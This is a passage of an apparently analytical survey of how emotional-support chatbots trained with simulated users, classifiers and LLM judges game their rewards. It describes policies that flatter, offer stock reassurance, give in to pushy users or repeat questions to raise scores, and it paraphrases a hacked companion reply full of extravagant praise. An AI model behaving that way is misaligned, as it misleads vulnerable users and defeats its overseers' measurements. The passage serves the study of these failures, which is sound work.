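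These figures also fit a less favourable account, in which praise was a shortcut to a higher score. Half of the 500 training scenarios have hidden intentions that call for advice, criticism of the problem, help with self-reflection, or an explanation of why other people acted as they did. Only 57 call for praise, and another 66 for agreement that the person is not at fault. If the score had closely reflected how well replies met the hidden intentions, advice and analysis should have become common, although some of this help may have been labelled as something else, since a question that prompts reflection is not obviously advice. A likely explanation for the mismatch, given in an appendix, is that the standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply does not address its goal.

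The remaining argument rests on grades from a language model, which scored the replies from 1 to 5 on empathic depth, insight into the core issue, practical solutions, guidance of the conversation and flexibility of style. Every policy trained with the standard simulated user beat the untrained model on all five. These grades are a partly independent check because they were not the training reward. But under the grading instructions, replies earn top marks for empathy by connecting a feeling to the user's deeper values, and none of the five scales measures whether reassurance is true. A reply that told the woman her anger showed a deep commitment to fairness could score very well.

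Wang and colleagues observe that models trained without the thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you". Those models still scored 61.7 and 68.3 on the benchmark, which suggests that the simulated users accepted a good deal of stock reassurance. The evidence is mixed, though, because the PPO model without thinking also scored 3.77 out of 5 for practical solutions, higher than the PPO model with thinking.

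One published conversation resembles the resignation letter case. The simulated user put forward an idea at a meeting, and the boss interrupted and said that it lacked depth. The user's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel the other person's determination to help. The model trained with PPO and thinking tells the user that they showed guts and describes speaking up as leadership. When the user asks what to do next, the model suggests talking privately with the boss, presenting the idea again with better framing, or taking time to rethink the approach. The boss may have been right, even if rude, but the model never asks what the idea was and would have given the same reply either way.

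Several explanations fit the data. The untrained model failed in three conversations out of four, so it had plenty of room for real improvement, and training may have taught it to work out what people want from a conversation. Training may instead have taught it that DeepSeek-V3's characters like encouragement. Both could have happened, with useful learning early on and exploitation later, as in the overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured. All of RLVER's evidence about empathy comes from language models. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people to talk to versions of the model saved at different points in training, then follow up on how those people were doing.

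### A user who is harder to please

Wang and colleagues repeated the PPO training with a more demanding simulated user. This user was strictly instructed not to disclose its hidden goal, and a reply had to address that goal to get a positive reaction. In the same conversations, replies raised the standard user's emotion score 52.4% of the time and the demanding user's 33.1% of the time. The demanding user also expressed its emotions and needs less fully, scoring 63.6% against 78.6% when rated by another language model.

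| Training | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard user, with thinking | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Standard user, without thinking | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding user, with thinking | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Demanding user, without thinking | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Models trained with the demanding user did worse on both tests, including the one that used that same user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict, reserved user gives the model too little feedback while it is still trying things out. This fits how the updates work, because when nearly every rollout scores low, the algorithm has little to distinguish better replies from worse ones. Writing out its thoughts first seems to have helped the model find the few replies that worked.

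The models trained with the standard user lost 14 to 20 points on the harder test. Any stricter test lowers scores, so the drop alone is not evidence of hacking. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it does not show how much of the gain survived. The models trained with the standard user still did better in the comparison, which suggests that they had learned more than how to get points from an easy-going user. But DeepSeek-V3 played both users, so replies that exploit its preferences could have worked on both.

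A developer who chooses the simulated user that produces the highest-scoring models would choose the lenient one. This may be the right choice, because a lenient user gives the policy more to learn from, but it may also introduce a preference for general encouragement into the reward. The developer cannot tell which is the case from scores produced by the same family of simulators.

### Users who push back

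Every RLVER character seeks support in good faith. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained models on simulated users who gaslight the chatbot, escalate, or press it for unconditional validation. The study ran 480 such conversations in eight matched conditions, or 60 per condition if divided equally. The scoring penalised formulaic replies. The RLVER model trained with PPO and thinking reached a final score of 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It also detected hidden intentions 47% more often.

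If the policy had relied mainly on stock phrases or on polite users, these conditions should have hurt it more. The policy could still have placated users, because a simulated user who demands unconditional validation may well calm down when the chatbot provides it, and a chatbot can give in without sounding formulaic.

The researchers also measured how well a model tracks the user's emotional state, separately from how much it improves that state. On this measure, the trained model did not differ significantly from the untrained one (p = 0.650). This result would be expected if training had taught the policy which replies raise the score but not how to read people better. However, the trained model's better detection of hidden intentions is evidence against this explanation, and a non-significant difference in a sample of this size does not prove that the two models track users equally well.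 The measure also covers only observable tracking, so the policy may detect more than its replies show. S K and colleagues limit their conclusion to this family of simulators and do not treat the gap "as evidence about internal understanding or clinical readiness".

### Rewards with more structure

In RLVER, each reply can add at most ten points and the conversation is short, so a policy has to please the simulated user on most turns to get near the top of the scale. This suggests that the safest strategy is to agree, praise and avoid anything that might lower the score. Other researchers have tried formulas that describe the user's state in more detail.

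Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, keep two scores from 0 to 100 for each simulated user. One is for negative emotion, which means anger in scenes of conflict and sadness or despair in scenes of support. The other is for the relationship, roughly how far the user trusts the chatbot and is willing to go on talking. For both scores, each scenario specifies a starting value, a realistic good outcome and a bad outcome. If x is the final value of one of the scores, then

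f(x) = (x − start) / (good − start) if x moved towards the good outcome

f(x) = −(x − start) / (bad − start) if x moved towards the bad outcome

and the reward is a weighted average of f for trust and f for negative emotion. Suppose anger starts at 80, with 30 as the good outcome, and trust starts at 20, with 50 as the good outcome. If the conversation ends with anger at 40 and trust at 35, the values are 0.8 for anger and 0.5 for trust, and equal weights give a reward of 0.65.

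The formula caps f at +1, so a policy gains nothing by pushing trust past 50. This removes part of the incentive for endless flattery. During training, the researchers also use a reward for each turn, which is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the rise in trust, divided by 100. The sum of these rewards over a conversation depends only on the user's negative emotion and trust at the start and end, so a policy cannot increase it by repeatedly upsetting the user and soothing them again.

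EIBench includes scenes in which the user pressures the chatbot, which should stay friendly but hold its ground. The good outcome is a less frustrated user who still hasn't got their way. But the reward formula includes only anger and trust, so a policy might earn the full reward by giving in, if that calms the simulated user. This is an inference, and the rules in the user's profile may prevent it. Existing models struggled in these scenes, so scoring well by giving in may be harder than the formula suggests. In scenes where the chatbot has to make up for its own mistake, a policy could similarly learn to apologise profusely without repairing anything.

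Training on these rewards raised Qwen3-8B's score on EIBench from −22.4 to +22.4, where +100 would mean a good outcome in every scene. It also raised the model's score on SAGE, which was not used in training, by 12.4 points. Zhu and colleagues therefore have better evidence than RLVER that the gains carry over to a different simulator, though not that they carry over to people.

*MICA* rewards progress towards a target. In this 2026 paper, Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe a user's unmet needs with three coordinates, for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy (roughly understanding, warmth and initiative). At the origin, every need has been met. The reward for a reply is the reduction in distance to the origin:

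reward = √(x² + y² + z²) before the reply − √(x² + y² + z²) after it

A reply that moves the user from (6, 8, 0) to (3, 4, 0) cuts the distance to the target from 10 to 5 and earns 5 points. A second reply that changes nothing earns 0. If the reward were closeness to the target instead, the second reply would earn as much as the first despite making no progress.

MICA also credits each reply with the progress that follows it. A question that increases the distance by 1 but leads to a decrease of 6 over the next turns gets a credit of 5, if later turns count in full. A policy can therefore learn to say something unwelcome when it leads to enough progress later in the same conversation. The credit does not include benefits that appear after the conversation ends, such as the next morning.

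A language model acting as judge sets the coordinates. It is separate from the model that plays the user, though the researchers used Qwen3-235B for both roles in training. The judge scores the chatbot's replies for three kinds of empathy, so the chatbot could exploit the scoring by putting one sentence of each kind into every reply. Squaring the coordinates gives some protection, because overshooting the origin then also counts as distance, but only if the judge detects when a user has had enough sympathy.

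Training with MICA raised Qwen3-32B's score from 68.9 to 84.2 on EMPA, the benchmark that supplied the training environment. The model gained only 1.7 points on each of two other tests of emotional intelligence. Those tests assess single replies or the understanding of emotions, so training in long conversations might not help much. Still, as with RLVER, the largest gain was on the test most like the training.

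Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained conversational systems that help users with practical goals. After each reply, their simulated user returns one of seven labels, such as satisfied, neutral or abusive. The researchers convert these to +1, 0 or −1 and then, as in GRPO, standardise the values across several replies to the same message to get what they call the emotion advantage. If three replies leave the user neutral and a fourth leaves the user satisfied, the fourth gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Because the labels are coarse, a cheerful phrase that tips the user from neutral to satisfied counts as much as solving the problem. A policy could therefore exploit the reward by adding enthusiasm and apologies, though this is an inference.

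The system's second reward depends on whether the user's task succeeds over the whole conversation, so a policy that only charms the user would do badly on it. In practical dialogue, emotion and success also tend to go together, because people are pleased when they get what they came for. Feng and colleagues report that adding the emotional signal improved task success and users' ratings overall, but had mixed effects on how accurately the system conveyed information.

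## How simulated users differ from people seeking support

All of these emotional rewards assume that a language model playing a distressed person reacts roughly as such a person would, but language models tend to play someone easier to help. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual simulated seeker as a person who explains the problem clearly, answers questions constructively, accepts a new way of looking at things and feels reassured within a few turns. The paper attributes this to language models' general tendency to behave in average, cooperative ways unless someone deliberately controls for it. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (Heo, Jin and Jo, 2026) similarly finds that simulators keep the underlying model's wordy, cooperative manner even when the prompt describes a particular character.

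The set-up probably adds to the effect, because a simulated user usually starts with a written summary of its problem and so can state the problem in full sentences. The woman with the resignation letter may know only that she can't sleep and can't face her manager again.

A policy can exploit each of these traits. If the simulated woman says in her first message that she is exhausted, ashamed and worried about money, the policy can score well by repeating those facts back to her. It gets no practice asking questions or noticing what she left out. If she cooperates, the policy can give advice after a single sympathetic sentence and she will thank it. A real person might reply that she tried that last month. If her mood improves after almost any warm reply, a few rounds of reassurance earn most of the reward. Because GRPO magnifies small differences in score, a slight preference for praise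 can determine what the policy learns.

### Help-seekers built from Reddit conversations

Heo and colleagues built a less agreeable simulator from 11,066 conversations in large Reddit communities such as r/offmychest and r/mentalhealth, deliberately keeping rude, very short and rambling messages. They gave each conversation a profile with a summary of the person's problem and nine features. Six are psychological: how the person copes, their style of expression, how much they resist help, how engaged they are, how much they disclose, and how they typically react to replies. The other three are message length, swearing and conversation length. A language model labelled the psychological features. In a check on 60 conversations, its labels matched human ones 84% of the time, although the human annotators agreed with each other only 57% of the time.

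The researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write the seeker's next message. They then added four small sets of extra weights, called experts, and a router that blends them according to the seeker's profile. The blend stays the same throughout the conversation, so a guarded seeker should remain guarded. After training, one expert mostly handled open, cooperative seekers and another mostly handled withdrawn ones.

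To test whether the simulator followed its profiles, the researchers labelled its conversations in the same way and compared the labels with the intended ones. The simulator's macro F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.55. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.43 and GPT-5 scored 0.32 when only prompted with the profile. For features such as resistance and self-disclosure, prompted models scored around 0.2 and the new simulator just over 0.4. A chat model told to play a resistant, secretive person will therefore often fail to do so, and even the specially trained simulator frequently departs from its profile.

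Three graduate students in clinical psychology judged how realistic the new simulator was by comparing its conversations with those of three existing simulators. Each pair of ten-turn conversations started from the same problem. Depending on the existing simulator, the students preferred the new one in 69% to 80% of comparisons for natural language, 67% to 72% for authenticity in the role, and 62% to 71% for psychological plausibility. Because both conversations in each pair were simulated, these results show that the new simulator is more convincing than the existing ones, but not how close it comes to a person.

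Heo and colleagues then used several simulators to test seven support models: GPT-5-mini, a Llama model, and five versions of that Llama model fine-tuned on support or counselling data. With cooperative simulators, all seven scored high on support skills and differed little. With the Reddit-based simulator, scores fell sharply and the ranking changed noticeably. Fluency held up, while the quality of suggestions and information dropped most. The models kept apologising to resistant seekers and kept asking similar questions when seekers said little.

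GPT-4o-mini gave these scores, and it might have marked the models down just because the seekers sounded unhappy. To check, two clinical psychology students rated 60 of the conversations on the same five-point scales. Their ratings were 1.58 points lower for suggestions and 0.90 lower for comforting than with one of the cooperative simulators, while GPT-4o-mini's were 1.07 and 0.83 lower. So the automatic judge did not cause the drop. However, its ratings for comforting correlated with the students' at only 0.38, the lowest correlation among the five support skills, and comforting is the skill closest to what an emotion score is meant to measure.

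The rankings differ, so at most one can be right for any given group of users. The students' preferences are a reason to trust the Reddit-based ranking more, but its simulated seekers may resist advice that real people would accept. Someone on Reddit may have resisted advice because it was bad. If the profile turns that reaction into a fixed level of resistance, the simulated person will also push back against good advice. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that some features would naturally change during a conversation. They also found that clients in transcripts of spoken counselling talk at greater length than Reddit users but disclose less, so a simulator that fits one group may not fit another.

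### Counsellors in the role of difficult clients

Yang and colleagues asked eight counsellors to play the person seeking support. All had doctoral-level training in psychology and at least three years of practice. They tested seven Chinese models built for emotional support and one general-purpose model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, from the family of assistants that respondents in a preliminary survey of 500 people used most. Each counsellor talked to three systems for up to 100 turns each, without knowing which systems they were, and played a different kind of difficult person each time. Three counsellors rated each system on ten five-point scales: human-likeness, engagement, empathy, personalisation, adaptive strategies, consistency, lack of repetition, helpfulness, mood improvement and safety.

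The table gives some of their ratings, with an average over all ten scales. The last column comes from a later test in which one language model played the difficult seeker and another did the rating.

| System | Average of ten scales | Empathy | Mood improvement | Mood improvement, simulated seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 3.27 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 1.14 |
| EmoLLM | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
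| SimPsyBot | 2.87 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| MindChat | 2.80 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 2.37 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
| PsyChat | 2.00 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| MeChat | 1.80 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1.02 |
| CPsyCounX | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Each system had three raters, so one unusually hard role could easily change the systems' ranking. Yang and colleagues treat the ratings as descriptive and used them mainly as a starting point for interviews of about 45 minutes with each counsellor.

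In the interviews, the counsellors said systems mistook indirect signs of danger for ordinary sadness or a casual goodbye. Systems also took metaphors literally and recognised an obvious emotion but not the sense of unfairness behind it. Many offered a line of empathy and then advice before finding out how the problem had arisen. The counsellors also objected to stock validation and excessive agreement. Some systems sided with the seeker so strongly that they could have reinforced a one-sided view of other people.

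The ten scales capture little of this. A reply that agreed with everything the woman said about her manager could get top marks for empathy if it made her feel understood, and for mood improvement if she cheered up. Yang and colleagues therefore added four scales. The first measures whether the system understands unstated feelings and needs, and the second whether it explores the problem before giving advice. On the third, for balanced support, unconditional agreement gets the lowest mark, and accepting the person's feelings while helping them see others more openly gets the highest. The fourth measures whether the support refers to the person's circumstances or could have gone to anyone.

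The researchers also built a simulator from the counsellors' behaviour, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 plays a seeker who can be unengaged, resistant, terse, secretive and emotionally volatile. They tested 17 systems on 50 cases with this simulator and with an ordinary one. The strongest models scored near the maximum on most scales with the ordinary simulator. With the difficult one, GPT-5.4 did best overall but scored only 1.52 for mood improvement, 69% lower than with the ordinary simulator.

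This simulator may be harder to comfort than the people it imitates. Counsellors playing difficult clients gave five of the eight systems between 2.33 and 3.67 for mood improvement, while all eight scored about 1 in the simulated conversations. Some of the gap comes from the automatic rater, which marked every system so low on this scale that its scores barely tracked the counsellors'. The simulator's design probably accounts for more. With a probability of 0.3, it makes the seeker's emotion worsen whatever the chatbot writes. If this applies independently at each turn, fewer than 3% of ten-turn conversations avoid it. Emotional volatility alone lowered SoulChat2.0's mood score from 3.24 to 1.10, whereas limited self-disclosure alone lowered it only to 2.92. RLVER's more demanding simulated user had already produced weaker models than its lenient one, so making a simulator harsher doesn't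 by itself make it a better source of reward.

### How simulators imitate users in general

Other studies compare simulated users directly with records of real ones. These studies cover general chat, online comments, emails and software projects rather than emotional support, so their results may not apply to people in distress.

Real users seldom give reactions clear enough to use as a training reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 user turns from conversations with ChatGPT. It found criticism in 14% of them, praise in about 1%, and neither in the rest. A dissatisfied user may just rephrase the request. The researchers therefore trained Gemma models to generate an assessment before each user message. The assessment includes a thought, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instruction,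 a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction and a few words of feedback. They call this latent feedback because the assistant never sees it.

The trained simulators criticised at more realistic moments than prompted Gemma models in two of the three sizes tested. Their ratings also correlated more strongly with those that human participants gave to their own conversations. Across 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, the correlation was 0.38 to 0.40 for trained simulators, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted ones, depending on model size. Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

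Writing like a user and judging like one were partly separate skills. A version trained to produce only the rating, without thoughts or written feedback, was best at matching users' criticism and estimating their ratings, but it wrote the least realistic messages. A developer who chooses a simulator because its messages sound human could get a worse source of reward.

The simulator HumanLM also separates what users think from how they write. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained it to infer a person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating, and rewarded it when a language-model judge found these consistent with what the person wrote. Models trained only to imitate people's replies picked up their tone but often expressed the opposite opinion. On data from 26,000 users, HumanLM's replies averaged 13.2% for agreement with the users' real replies, against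 10.4% for the best alternative. In chats with AI assistants, HumanLM scored only about 6%.

The researchers also asked 111 people to answer a Reddit post about a personal problem and compare their answer with three simulated versions. HumanLM's version was the most similar for 41% of them, and its average similarity score was 6.5 out of 10. The paper reports the share who found it at least mostly similar as 55.9% in one place and 68.6% in another. These participants were commenting on someone else's problem, which is a different task from describing their own and reacting to help.

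Large chat models are also poor at writing like users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from RLVER's, found in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that GPT-5 and a large Qwen model wrote long, heavily hedged messages that read like an assistant's. The team trained a smaller model with a reward for messages that a judge could not tell from the real user's. In a test with 360 participants, people choosing between a real message and one from this model picked the model's 57% of the time for chats and 50% of the time, or chance, for Reddit threads.

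The judge in that experiment was open to reward hacking. In preliminary runs, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, so the researchers capped the reward. A simulated user trained this way can therefore learn to exploit the judge's errors before anyone uses it to train a support chatbot.

### Ranking systems and training them

Developers use simulators both to rank finished systems and to supply a training reward, and a simulator that ranks systems correctly can still supply a bad reward. Suppose a simulated user's mood score rises by 3 points whenever a chatbot writes "you're not alone". Existing chatbots use the phrase once or twice in a conversation, so the error adds 3 to 6 points to each score. If the chatbots otherwise differ by 20 points, their order stays correct. But a policy trained on the score can learn to use the phrase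 ten times and gain 30 points without helping anyone more. Conversely, a lenient simulator that can't rank strong systems, because it gives them all nearly the same score, may still supply a useful reward for training a weak model.

Even when simulators are used to rank AI agents, the one that resembles real users more closely is not always more accurate. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on apps, documents and other projects. They checked whether each simulator's ranking of nine agents matched the ranking based on real users' reactions, whether its users behaved like the real population, and whether it preserved each person's goals, requirements and character. The best simulator at ranking had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.67 with the ranking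 based on real users. Another simulator resembled real users more closely on both of the other measures but reached only 0.44. The same language model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so its biases could affect both rankings.

Zhou and colleagues also tested checks for simulated users by planting ten faults in a simulator, such as changing the user's goal, ending the session early or telling the user to approve broken work. Three existing sets of checks detected six, five and six of the faults. None detected that the simulated user favoured one agent, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work. The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults, but were designed after the researchers had seen where the others failed. In one session with no planted fault, a simulated user called both agents' work "perfect", although one had delivered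 a logo and banner and the other had only written instructions for making them. A similar failure in emotional support would be a simulated user who reports the same improvement in mood after a list of compliments as after a useful conversation.

Unlike the comparisons above, Naous and colleagues directly tested what happens when a policy trains on a simulator's score, though in general chat. They used GRPO to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters on simulators' ratings, then had Gemini check its answers to a separate set of tasks against lists of requirements. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of the requirements. Training on ratings from a prompted simulator raised this to 40.5%, and training on ratings from the simulator with latent feedback raised it to 41.4%. Training on the ratings therefore improved results on a measure that was not part of the reward. But a language model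 again did the grading, and it is easier to check whether an answer meets a requirement than whether a person feels supported. The simulator with latent feedback also added less than one percentage point over the prompted one, although its ratings agreed considerably better with people's.

In emotional support, the corresponding evidence comes from adversarial conversations with RLVER's model and from other automated tests, to which RLVER's and EIBench's gains only partly carried over. Yang and colleagues also improved a small model's scores with difficult seekers by training it on GPT-5.4's conversations with such seekers. The model learned to imitate GPT-5.4's replies rather than search for whatever raised the simulated mood, and the researchers tested it on the same simulator. Their result shows that difficult conversations are useful for training, but not that the simulator's score would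 remain reliable as a reward.

### What simulation makes possible

Training on real people would also have serious drawbacks. Reinforcement learning works by trying out replies, including bad ones, and early in training the policy may give a desperate person a dismissive or dangerous reply. Training with simulated users avoids that harm. It also lets developers present the same person, with the same problem, to two versions of a model, whereas a real person would bring the first conversation into the second.

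Simulators offer the same advantages when people are learning to give support. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), twelve trained peer supporters, who offer non-clinical help based on their own experience, chatted with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. The researchers chose a simulated client because it allowed controlled, repeatable practice at low risk. Six mental health professionals reviewed the conversations and found that the supporters had missed signs of distress and given advice too early. The professionals could find these mistakes without anyone in distress receiving the replies, though a real client might have reacted differently from GPT-4o.

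Simulation also lets developers rehearse situations that are rare in ordinary data. With the Reddit-based simulator, they can request hundreds of conversations with people who avoid their problems and barely reply, and see which support models fail them. Some of the most important situations are still difficult to rehearse. The counsellors listed hints of serious danger among the main features of difficult conversations, but because of the safety controls in language models, Yang and colleagues did not instruct their simulator to produce them. A policy trained only with that simulator would get little or no practice in recognising these hints.

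## Training on empathy identifiers and learned judges

Developers can also reward the text of the reply itself, without simulating a person. In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot using rewards from three small classifiers. Their system, EmpRL, is now mainly of historical interest because its policy has only 220 million parameters, but its reward avoids a weakness found in many later designs.

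### Matching the empathy of a human reply

EmpRL's three empathy identifiers each rate one form of empathy in a reply as absent, weak or strong. Emotional reaction means responding with feelings such as warmth or concern. Interpretation means conveying an understanding of what the person is going through, and exploration means asking about it. The researchers trained the identifiers on 3,084 crowdworker-labelled posts and replies from mental-health communities on Reddit. Some levels were rare, with only 152 replies showing a strong emotional reaction.

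The policy learned from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of almost 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional event and another responds. For each message, the identifiers rate both the policy's reply and the human listener's reply. The reward is

reward = exp(−L)

where L adds up the cross-entropy between the two replies' levels for the three kinds of empathy. If the human reply's levels count as definite labels, the reward equals the product of three probabilities, each being the probability that the policy's reply has the same level as the human one.

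Suppose the human listener showed a strong emotional reaction but offered no interpretation and asked nothing. The identifiers give the policy's reply a 0.9 probability of matching the listener on emotional reaction and 0.8 on interpretation, but only 0.5 on exploration because the reply ends with something like a question. The reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If the policy drops the question and the exploration probability rises to 0.9, the reward becomes 0.65.

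So EmpRL's reward is highest when the reply shows as much empathy as the human listener's, which may be very little. If the reward added up the three levels instead, the policy could score well by putting sympathy, interpretation and a question into every reply. Under EmpRL, such replies lose points whenever the human listener did something simpler. The best-scoring replies therefore stay within the range of what people write, which gives some protection against extremal Goodhart.

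A policy could still exploit the identifiers, because they measure how much empathy a reply shows and not whether it is true or useful. In one example, the speaker mentions that the toy shop chain Toys "R" Us has closed. EmpRL's model replies that the speaker must be really sorry and asks where else they can take the kids, though the speaker has mentioned no children. Ma and colleagues present this reply as covering both emotional and cognitive empathy. The target is also only as good as the listener's reply. Here, the listener said they remembered the closure and found it sad.

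EmpRL also uses a KL penalty. Without it, the model's perplexity, a measure of fluency where lower is better, kept rising during training, so the researchers used a version without the penalty that had trained for only 600 steps instead of 1,600. Its perplexity was already 14.5, compared with 12.9 for the full system. Its match with human empathy levels was about half a point lower on a 100-point scale, so the penalty mostly protected fluency.

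Reinforcement learning raised that match from 65.7 to 69.4, but the same identifiers supplied both the reward and the test score. Ma and colleagues also asked three graduate students from their research team to rate replies to 100 messages without knowing which system wrote them. The students and the identifiers disagreed about ChatGPT:

| System | Match with human empathy levels | Students' rating of empathy (1 to 5) |
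|---|---|---|
| EmpRL | 69.4 | 3.73 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 67.7 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 64.8 | 4.19 |

The identifiers may have measured the match correctly, since ChatGPT may have shown more empathy than the human listeners did. In that case, how closely a reply resembles one listener's is a poor guide to how empathetic readers will find it. The students did not rate the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the only evidence that this stage helped is automatic scores.

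### Detecting sentiment and laughter in users' messages

A classifier can also score what the user writes next. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 46,000 pairs of user messages and replies. They computed 30 possible rewards from these conversations. For the user-sentiment reward, they used a model trained to predict emojis in tweets to estimate which of 64 emojis suited the user's message, and gave each emoji a positive or negative weight. The laughter reward counted strings such as "ha" and "lol".

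Users could vote individual replies up or down. On average, sentiment and laughter were higher after upvoted replies than after downvoted ones. The researchers chose their rewards by comparing such averages, which show the direction of the relationship better than its strength. Conversation length, a popular measure of engagement, was no higher for upvoted replies.

The researchers trained new chatbots on the stored conversations, without letting them try out replies on users. A chatbot trained with a standard learning method quickly exploited a reward for asking questions by asking nothing else. Many of its questions were ungrammatical, and it made every message as long as it could. Adding a KL penalty made its sentences plausible again.

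Eighty people recruited online then chatted with the chatbots. The two chatbots in the last rows below trained on a mixture of eight rewards, including sentiment and laughter, with the penalty in place. The scores for reactions and votes are standardised, so zero is average.

| Chatbot | Users' sentiment and laughter | Votes | Quality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | −0.04 | 0.27 | 2.65 |
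| First trained version | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.23 |
| Second trained version | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.98 |

Positive reactions were correlated with upvotes in the stored conversations, but across these three chatbots, votes and quality fell as positive reactions rose. The differences in quality alone are within the margin of error, but the sum of five ratings, including fluency and empathy, also fell, from 16.0 to 12.2 and 11.3. Jaques and colleagues suspect that their dataset was too small and that the chatbots repeated the few kinds of conversation that had scored well. If so, the training data may be as much at fault as the rewards.

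They also trained chatbots on one reward at a time. The chatbot rewarded for sounding positive drew the most positive reactions from users, but they gave it the lowest quality rating of the eight, 1.90. People may respond cheerfully to a cheerful chatbot out of politeness, and a sentiment detector cannot distinguish that from relief. However, the chatbot trained on users' sentiment had the highest quality rating, 2.60, so the signal had some value. These chatbots were very weak by current standards and the conversations were small talk, but the users were real people.

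### A human-likeness judge and its strange favourites

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe several cases of reward hacking in a more recent model. They work at NatureSelect, a start-up that develops an AI companion. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on companion and role-play conversations, then trained it with two rewards, one for empathy and one for sounding like a person.

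The human-likeness reward is 1 if a judge rates a reply as more likely to come from a human than from a machine, and 0 otherwise. The first judge was a general language model with a written prompt. The reward kept rising during training while the policy's replies became stranger.

The paper's appendix contains one of these replies. It opens with two questions about secular morality and a claim to understand none of it. It then describes the reader as free, loved and fearless, and calls them "the hero in my heart". It dismisses conventional morals as a shackle made up by people who don't understand the reader. The last sentence addresses the reader as a socially anxious friend and breaks down into repetitions of the word "you".

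Gemini 2.5 Pro classified this text as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100, although it had been prompted to watch for disjointed sentences, exaggerated emotion and meaningless filler. In its written explanation, it treated the repetition and fragments as signs of a person overcome by feeling and concluded that an AI would have written something more polished. Asking for written reasons did not prevent the error, and the reasons sound convincing to someone who has not read the text.

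The reply is odd, and it would also be bad for a lonely reader because it combines extravagant praise with contempt for other people's rules. The judge's instructions covered only whether the text sounded human, so they included no criterion for marking down either fault. One example can't show whether the praise itself raised the reward or merely came with the emotional style.

The researchers collected such hacked outputs and tested several judges on them. The table shows how often each judge was correct on these outputs and on an ordinary test set of human and machine replies.

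| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hacked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| NatureSelect's judge without context | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| NatureSelect's judge with context | 89.5% | 31.3% |

Gemini mistook seven in eight of the hacked outputs, all machine-generated, for human writing. Some of this is a selection effect, because the researchers chose outputs that had deceived a judge, and any similar judge would tend to do badly on them. The researchers do not name the model that supplied the reward, so it may be one of those in the table. The sample may also be small. The percentages would all fit a set of 96 outputs, in which case the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by four outputs.

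If the ordinary test set contained equal numbers of human and machine replies, the prompted judges did no better on it than about what a coin toss would have achieved. In that case, the policy was training on a score that had little to do with human-likeness from the start, and a check before training would have shown this. Newer models may be better at this task, but training against a newer judge will also push the policy towards that judge's errors, which nobody has collected yet.

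### Why detecting old exploits was not enough

NatureSelect trained two judges to replace the prompted one. The first, which reads only the reply, recognised 90.6% of the hacked outputs, but using it as the reward also led to severe hacking. The policy learned to produce replies that sounded natural, whether or not they made logical sense.

This judge saw only the chatbot's reply, so it could not tell whether the reply fitted the conversation. If the woman with the resignation letter writes about her manager and the chatbot answers "haha same, just got home, what a day", the judge has to give full marks, because a person could easily have written those words. Its 90% accuracy applied only to whether isolated text sounds human.

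The second judge also reads the preceding conversation. To train it, Zhang and colleagues replaced the last reply in human conversations with one from a language model. They also swapped the final user messages between pairs of conversations but kept the replies, so that the replies no longer fitted. The judge recognised only 31.3% of the hacked outputs, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was the only one of the two judges that they found usable for reinforcement learning.

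There are several possible reasons for this. The policy found the hacked outputs while training on a different judge. With a new judge, it moves towards whatever that judge overrates and may never produce the old style. The empathy reward may also have discouraged incoherent speeches. And if the researchers stored the hacked outputs without the surrounding conversations, the second judge lacked information it normally relies on. A collection of known exploits records only what one policy found against one judge. It is useful for checking whether a known fault has returned, but a high score on it does not show that a judge is safe to optimise.

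"Usable" is the researchers' own assessment, and the gain in human-likeness seems to have been modest. On a public benchmark of human-likeness, the starting model scored 2.85. Fine-tuning on conversations raised this to 3.08, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 3.12.

### A reward model that preferred long replies

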